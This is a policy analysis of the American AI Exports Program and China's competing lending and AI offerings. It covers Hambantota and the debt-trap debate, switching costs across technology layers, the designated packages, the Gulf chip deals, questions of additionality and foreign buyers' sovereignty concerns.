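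Chinese suppliers and lenders hold a different kind of leverage. Suppliers can delay repairs, spare parts or software updates, and lenders can use the terms of their loan contracts. *How China Lends* (2021), a study of 100 Chinese loan contracts by Anna Gelpern and colleagues, found that many let the lender cancel the loan and demand immediate repayment in broadly defined circumstances, and that many kept the debt out of joint restructurings with other creditors. China Eximbank also puts confidentiality clauses in its loans to governments, according to EXIM, so citizens may not know what their government has agreed to.

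It is harder to show that this leverage changes what governments do. DFRLab cites research finding that countries receiving more Chinese commercial-style state finance vote with China more often at the United Nations. But it also cites a study of Latin America in which governments that already disagreed with Washington were more inclined to borrow from China, so some of the agreement with China probably came before the loans.

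In AI, the American government has more direct powers than the Chinese government. It can refuse replacement chips and order a company to shut off a model that runs on American servers. A Chinese open-weight model keeps working once a buyer has downloaded it, whatever Beijing later decides, although the buyer may get no further versions. American conditions can also extend to a buyer's other suppliers and investments. Fudan University notes that the UAE agreed to remove Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. American export rules are public, and companies can challenge or lobby against them, which is an advantage over a secret loan contract but does little to help a customer who has already lost access.

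### The debt trap and Hambantota

Cronin and Lai write that the Belt and Road "created the debt trap" and that Chinese AI may now create a worse "tech trap". The Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney popularized the idea of the debt trap in 2017. The strong version is that China deliberately lends poor countries more than they can repay so that it can take strategic assets when they default.

The standard example is the port of Hambantota, on Sri Lanka's southern coast, close to one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. China Eximbank financed its construction with loans of $307 million and later $757 million. The port opened in 2010 and lost money. In 2017 the Sri Lankan government leased it for 99 years to China Merchants Port, a Chinese state-owned company, for about $1.12 billion. The lease made it look as if China had seized the port as collateral for its loans.

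Deborah Brautigam and Meg Rithmire give a different account in *The Chinese 'Debt Trap' Is a Myth* (2021). The idea for the port came from Sri Lankan politicians, and a Canadian engineering company had judged it feasible years earlier, in a study that Canada's aid agency paid for. In 2017 the port's loans made up only about 5 percent of the debt payments due from Sri Lanka that year. Sri Lanka still owed China Eximbank for those loans after leasing out the port, and it used the lease payment to rebuild its dollar reserves. Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri reached a similar conclusion in *Debunking the Myth of 'Debt-trap Diplomacy'* (2020), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House. They blame Sri Lanka's debt crisis mainly on heavy borrowing in international bond markets.

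This is convincing against the claim of a deliberate plot, but it does not show that the port was a good investment or that the lease gave China no influence. A lender can gain influence from a bad loan without planning to. Sri Lanka leased the port because it was short of dollars, and Chinese loans were part of what it owed. In August 2022, a few months after defaulting on its foreign debt, Sri Lanka asked China to postpone a tracking ship's visit to Hambantota, then allowed the ship to dock over India's objections.

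The American program creates little of this risk now, mostly because it has lent so little. That could change if EXIM financed public data centers on a large scale. For deals with foreign governments, the bank requires a guarantee from the finance ministry, while some competitors accept an informal understanding that the state will pay. The borrowing country's taxpayers would then owe the money even if nobody used the data center, as Kenyans do for Konza.

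### Lock-in, layer by layer

A country can owe its supplier nothing and still find it too expensive to switch. DFRLab argues that each layer a country buys from China makes the next Chinese layer more convenient, because the parts already work together, and that switching costs add up. The same reasoning applies to an American package. Neither DFRLab nor Cronin and Lai measure how much it would cost a country to leave, and the cost probably differs a lot between layers.

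Chips age quickly. Large cloud companies write off their servers over roughly five or six years, so a buyer can change suppliers far sooner than Sri Lanka can with its port. But a buyer that wants to stay current also has to buy again every few years and, in many countries, needs a new American license each time. Software makes switching harder, because a great deal of code written for NVIDIA's CUDA platform does not run directly on Huawei's chips. DFRLab reports that Huawei's weaker chips are often good enough for running finished models, as opposed to training them.

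Cloud contracts commonly last from one to a few years, but technical dependence is usually a bigger obstacle to switching providers than the end date. A ministry that only rents servers and storage can move fairly easily. One that has built its systems on a provider's own databases, identity checks and security tools has to rewrite and retest those systems, and pay for both the old and new ones during the move.

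**Models** are the easiest layer to replace. Many applications can switch models with small changes, though staff have to check the results again and may lose any special training they gave the old model. Whether a model is open or closed matters as much as its nationality. The supplier of a closed model can withdraw it, as Anthropic's customers found in June, but a country that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it for as long as the hardware lasts.

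**Data, applications and trained staff** are the hardest to move. A health service may need years to clean its patient records, connect them to a new system and teach thousands of employees to use it. Those employees then have habits, certificates and contacts that tie them to one supplier. China's training courses may therefore create more lasting ties than its data centers. Technical standards may do so too. DFRLab reports that China has reached 108 agreements on standards with 65 countries, regions and institutions, and that some of these agreements make finance for large projects conditional on using Chinese standards.

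Not all American advocates of the program see lock-in as a problem. CNAS hopes the program will "lock in an enduring advantage" for American and allied exporters over Chinese ones, but the same document also recommends shared technical standards so that buyers do not depend on a single vendor. The two aims are compatible if a buyer can move easily from Microsoft to Google but not from Google to Alibaba. That would help a government that worries about depending on one company, but not one that worries about depending on Washington.

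## What has the program delivered, and do foreign buyers want it?

By early December 2026 the program had a list of approved packages but apparently no sales. The largest deals for American AI chips in this period, with three Gulf states, came from direct talks between governments. Many other governments want American AI, but they worry about depending on Washington for it.

### From 78 applications to 33 packages

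Commerce was supposed to invite proposals for the program by October 21, 2025, but did not do so until April 2026. Consortia had submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026).

Current and former Commerce officials differ on whether 78 applications is a lot. David Fogel, an assistant secretary of commerce, told a congressional hearing that it was probably three times the department's internal estimate, according to the news agency IANS in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Former Commerce officials had expected far more, according to a Politico report cited in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi. The number is weak evidence of demand either way, because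 a pre-set consortium can apply without having a buyer.

Commerce designated the first 33 packages on November 16, about two months later than its timetable implied. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 anchor companies on the published list, because several lead more than one consortium. Some of the other 45 applications may still be under review.

Microsoft, an anchor, runs one of the world's largest cloud computing services. Palo Alto Networks sells security software and Snowflake sells a platform for storing and analyzing data, so both need partners to supply the chips.

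The package led by Salesforce, which makes sales and customer service software, consists largely of products the company already sells. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes AI agents that run on models from Salesforce and other companies, hosted on Salesforce's cloud architecture. Informatica handles the data. A ministry that buys this package subscribes to software and can start using it without building a data center. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

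The first project to carry the program's name is a planned 250-megawatt data center that would be Korea's largest. The Korean retail group Shinsegae and the American AI developer Reflection AI signed a memorandum of understanding for it on March 16, 2026, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attending. The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm to build Korea's largest AI* (2026) called it the first partnership under the program, although Commerce did not open applications until two weeks later. *Shinsegae chairman joins US AI supply chain push in Washington* (Lee, 2026) reported that the partners were still setting up their joint venture and looking for a site in September.

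No company or agency appears to have announced a sale of a designated package. Three weeks is too soon to judge the packages by their sales, since a government can take a year to buy much simpler things. The on-demand route, which opened on November 30, may produce results sooner because each application starts from a particular deal.

### The Gulf deals

In May 2025, two months before Trump created the program, the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates buy up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. American officials had spent a year in high-level talks to reach the agreement, according to *America's AI Exports Program* from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The first license covered chips for data centers that American companies run in the UAE but none for the Emirati company G42, according to *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* in Tom's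 Hardware.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Newswav's *Saudi AI firm Humain signs major Nvidia chip deal after US approval*. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish to give chipmakers and data center operators more certainty.

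Chips have reached both countries. In May 2026, a year after the agreement, the UAE's ambassador confirmed that a first batch had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy expects the first 500 megawatts of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi to start up in 2026. But in mid-November Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which relies on satellite images and company disclosures, still listed OpenAI's data center in Abu Dhabi as under construction. Epoch AI projects that the data center will reach 1,000 megawatts in early 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion.

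Humain's plans go well beyond its first license. Fortune (2025) reported a deal with Nvidia and Amazon to put 150,000 chips in Riyadh, plus a 500-megawatt data center for Elon Musk's company xAI. Luma AI, an American video startup, is an early customer and is moving some of its computing to Saudi Arabia. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* treats this as a sign that the data centers will find users, but it's a weak one because Humain had just led a $900 million investment in Luma.

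In the newest deal, the US Department of Commerce agreed on November 23, 2026, to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. The deal includes rules on physical and remote access to the chips and on checking customers' identities.

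The program seems to have played no part in these deals. The UAE agreement is older than the program, and Commerce approved the chips for G42 and Humain months before it invited consortia to apply. The Qatar announcement came a week after the first designations and doesn't mention them. These buyers needed a license from Washington but had plenty of money of their own. IFP points out that officials can't spend a year negotiating with each of dozens of countries, which is a reason to have a standing program for other countries.

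### Would the deals have happened anyway?

Additionality is the extent to which public support produces deals that would not have happened without it. If American diplomats help sell a $5 billion data center to a country that had already decided to buy it, the additionality is zero.

Writing before the June deadline, Winter-Levy and Tawil argue in Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program is heading toward "claiming credit for deals U.S. firms were going to close anyway." Their main example is the Korean data center. They doubt that South Korea needed a push, because it is a close ally with a strong technology industry and established American suppliers. Official backing may have persuaded a retail company to enter an unfamiliar business, but Lutnick's presence at the signing isn't evidence that it did.

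Winter-Levy and Tawil trace the problem to the call for proposals, which named no priority countries. The government asked applicants what help they wanted, but not what was blocking their sales. Winter-Levy and Tawil would make each company identify the specific obstacle to a deal and explain how the program would remove it.

The totals that agencies publish are little help in judging what the program has delivered. In October 2026, the US Department of Commerce credited its advocacy with more than $383 billion of deals since Trump took office, over five times the figure for the same period under Biden (*Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals*, 2026). In July, the State Department had told Congress that it had contributed to more than $515 billion in commercial gains. Both agencies can count the same deal, and neither total shows what companies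 would have sold without the agencies' help.

Comparing the foreign sales of designated companies with those of rejected applicants would provide better evidence. If the two groups sell similar amounts, designation probably made little difference. The comparison would somewhat overstate the program's effect, since Commerce presumably picked the stronger offers. Records of individual deals would also help if they showed, for example, that a bank had refused to finance a data center until EXIM guaranteed the loan, or that a buyer who had chosen Huawei switched to an American supplier once a faster license review made American delivery dates credible.

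IFP wants Commerce to track how soon data centers start operating, how much customers use them and whether they renew their cloud contracts. These measures would reveal projects that were announced but not built, though they wouldn't show whether Korea would have built a busy data center in Seoul without the program.

Supporters reply that companies left alone will sell where they expect the most profit, which is often not where the United States needs them for strategic reasons. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* argues that buyers often can't judge what AI would be worth to them over the long term, while exporters struggle to coordinate and to find finance. IFP adds that modest help can decide a contested deal. Political risk insurance, for instance, can bring in private investors who would otherwise stay away.

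The supporters disagree about which countries should get that help. IFP would spend scarce resources on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and none on places where American companies are already strong. The Foundation for American Innovation would focus on swing states and treaty allies, which include South Korea.

Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that the deals that most need government help often have the weakest business case. In May 2024, for example, Microsoft and G42 announced a one-gigawatt data center in Kenya with strong support from both governments. The project would have scored very well on additionality, but according to IFP, construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because there was too little demand.

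The program may not have enough staff. The Foreign Commercial Service, which runs it overseas, has about 200 staff and works at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts. At the July hearing, officials faced questions about whether Commerce and State had enough people for their growing role in promoting exports. Fogel answered that the service's offices cover about 95 percent of world GDP. But the countries in the other 5 percent are mostly small or poor, and their ministries are more likely to need someone to explain what the program offers.

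Licensing has also been delayed. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* described trouble in the licensing bureau in the spring of 2026, while senior officials were occupied with the war in Iran. Priority review is worth less if the bureau is processing all applications very slowly.

### What buyers are afraid of

Governments increasingly talk about "AI sovereignty", meaning the ability to develop, use and govern AI on their own terms. Michael Kratsios of the White House has promised to respect it. But Chilukuri and Scanlon warn that many countries want to define it for themselves, according to Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026).

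European governments already depend heavily on American clouds and worry about becoming more dependent. France put its national Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud, argued for years about whether American authorities could access the data, and finally moved to a French supplier. GPPi fears that Washington could make access to restricted technology conditional on buying American products across the whole stack. It also sees an opportunity for European companies to join consortia. Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and Siemens showed some interest when Commerce asked for comments in late 2025.

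India buys American chips but wants to develop its own AI models. Its IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, subsidizes computing power for startups and researchers and supports Indian companies that train models. A full-stack package includes more than a buyer like India wants, though buyers can order single layers instead.

Many lower-income countries face obstacles besides sovereignty. Some lack reliable electricity, and some governments don't yet know what they would use AI for. In mid-2025 only 33 countries had any public cloud computing capacity for AI within their borders, according to IFP. It expects countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria to keep dealing with both Washington and Beijing. Indonesia relies on the United States for security and on Chinese investment for much of its telecom infrastructure. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave it another reason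 to hedge in November, when it began requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia and Brazil.

### Four remedies and one problem they leave

**Local data centers** are the most obvious remedy. They let a government keep sensitive data in the country, under its own courts and inspectors, and comply with laws against sending such data abroad. But they are expensive, and a small country may not have enough customers to use one's full capacity.

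**Confidential computing** protects data while a chip is processing it. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to process it, and the cloud operator could in principle read it then. A chip with confidential computing processes data in an isolated area that the operator's staff and software can't see into. Customers can check remotely that this protection is on before they send any data. Many American cloud companies already sell confidential computing. It would address much of the French worry about snooping, provided the customer trusts the chipmaker.

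**Partner companies** give a buyer some local control and some of the revenue. Shinsegae would have this role in Korea, and the French developer Mistral could supply the models for a package in France if Commerce made an exception. Winter-Levy and Tawil suggest going further by letting a foreign government describe what it needs and choose among American companies competing to supply it.

**Independent evaluation** would let buyers test American models for themselves. IFP proposes a kit of software and hardware that governments could use to check a model's security and compliance with local law. If the kit were combined with confidential computing, officials could test a closed model without seeing its weights and confirm that the version they tested is the one in use.

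None of these prevents Washington or the supplier from cutting off the service. That risk became real in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models on government orders. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order showed the program's strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision makers in Washington.

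Some of the program's supporters want to keep the power to cut buyers off. IFP recommends cloud services run by American companies partly because the provider can "revoke access if necessary", which helps keep computing power from Chinese users, and partly because cloud customers tend to stay. For an official in Jakarta or Paris, these are two of the main reasons to hesitate. For essential services, a government could reduce the risk by keeping a second supplier or by running an open-weight model, which today is often Chinese, on its own servers.

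### What China can offer now

China has few AI chips to spare. IFP cites estimates from the Bureau of Industry and Security and the research firm SemiAnalysis that Chinese manufacturers made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, far fewer than China needed. IFP expected American companies to produce about 11 million that year, at least 13 times as many. The gap in computing power was probably wider, because American chips are generally faster. Commerce has promised Qatar 300,000 chips, which is more than the lower estimate of China's entire output for 2025.

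Chinese companies could still sell small systems. CNAS notes that Alibaba and Huawei market "AI in a box" abroad. These bundles combine chips, cloud software and trained models for customers without much technical expertise. IFP found that Chinese suppliers sell most of them at home, though Huawei and the speech-technology company iFlytek advertise one of theirs to nearly 70 countries. A tax office that wants to digitize its records may need a few dozen chips, so China's chip shortage matters much less there than for a gigawatt data center.

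Open-weight models need no export capacity because anyone can download them. GPPi describes several recent Chinese models as close to the world's best and widely adopted globally. American companies use them too, and politicians in Washington have debated restricting this use.

How widely Chinese models are adopted depends on the measure. Download figures include automated and repeated downloads, and someone who downloads a model may never use it. Counts of the text that models process through online marketplaces are closer to real use, but they cover only those marketplaces' customers, who are mostly software developers. Neither measure captures continued use by a ministry that downloads a model once and runs it on its own servers for years. Such a ministry is the customer the American program is most intended to win, and it may be running the Chinese model on Nvidia chips. An American pre-set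 package can't include that combination, because the rules exclude Chinese models.
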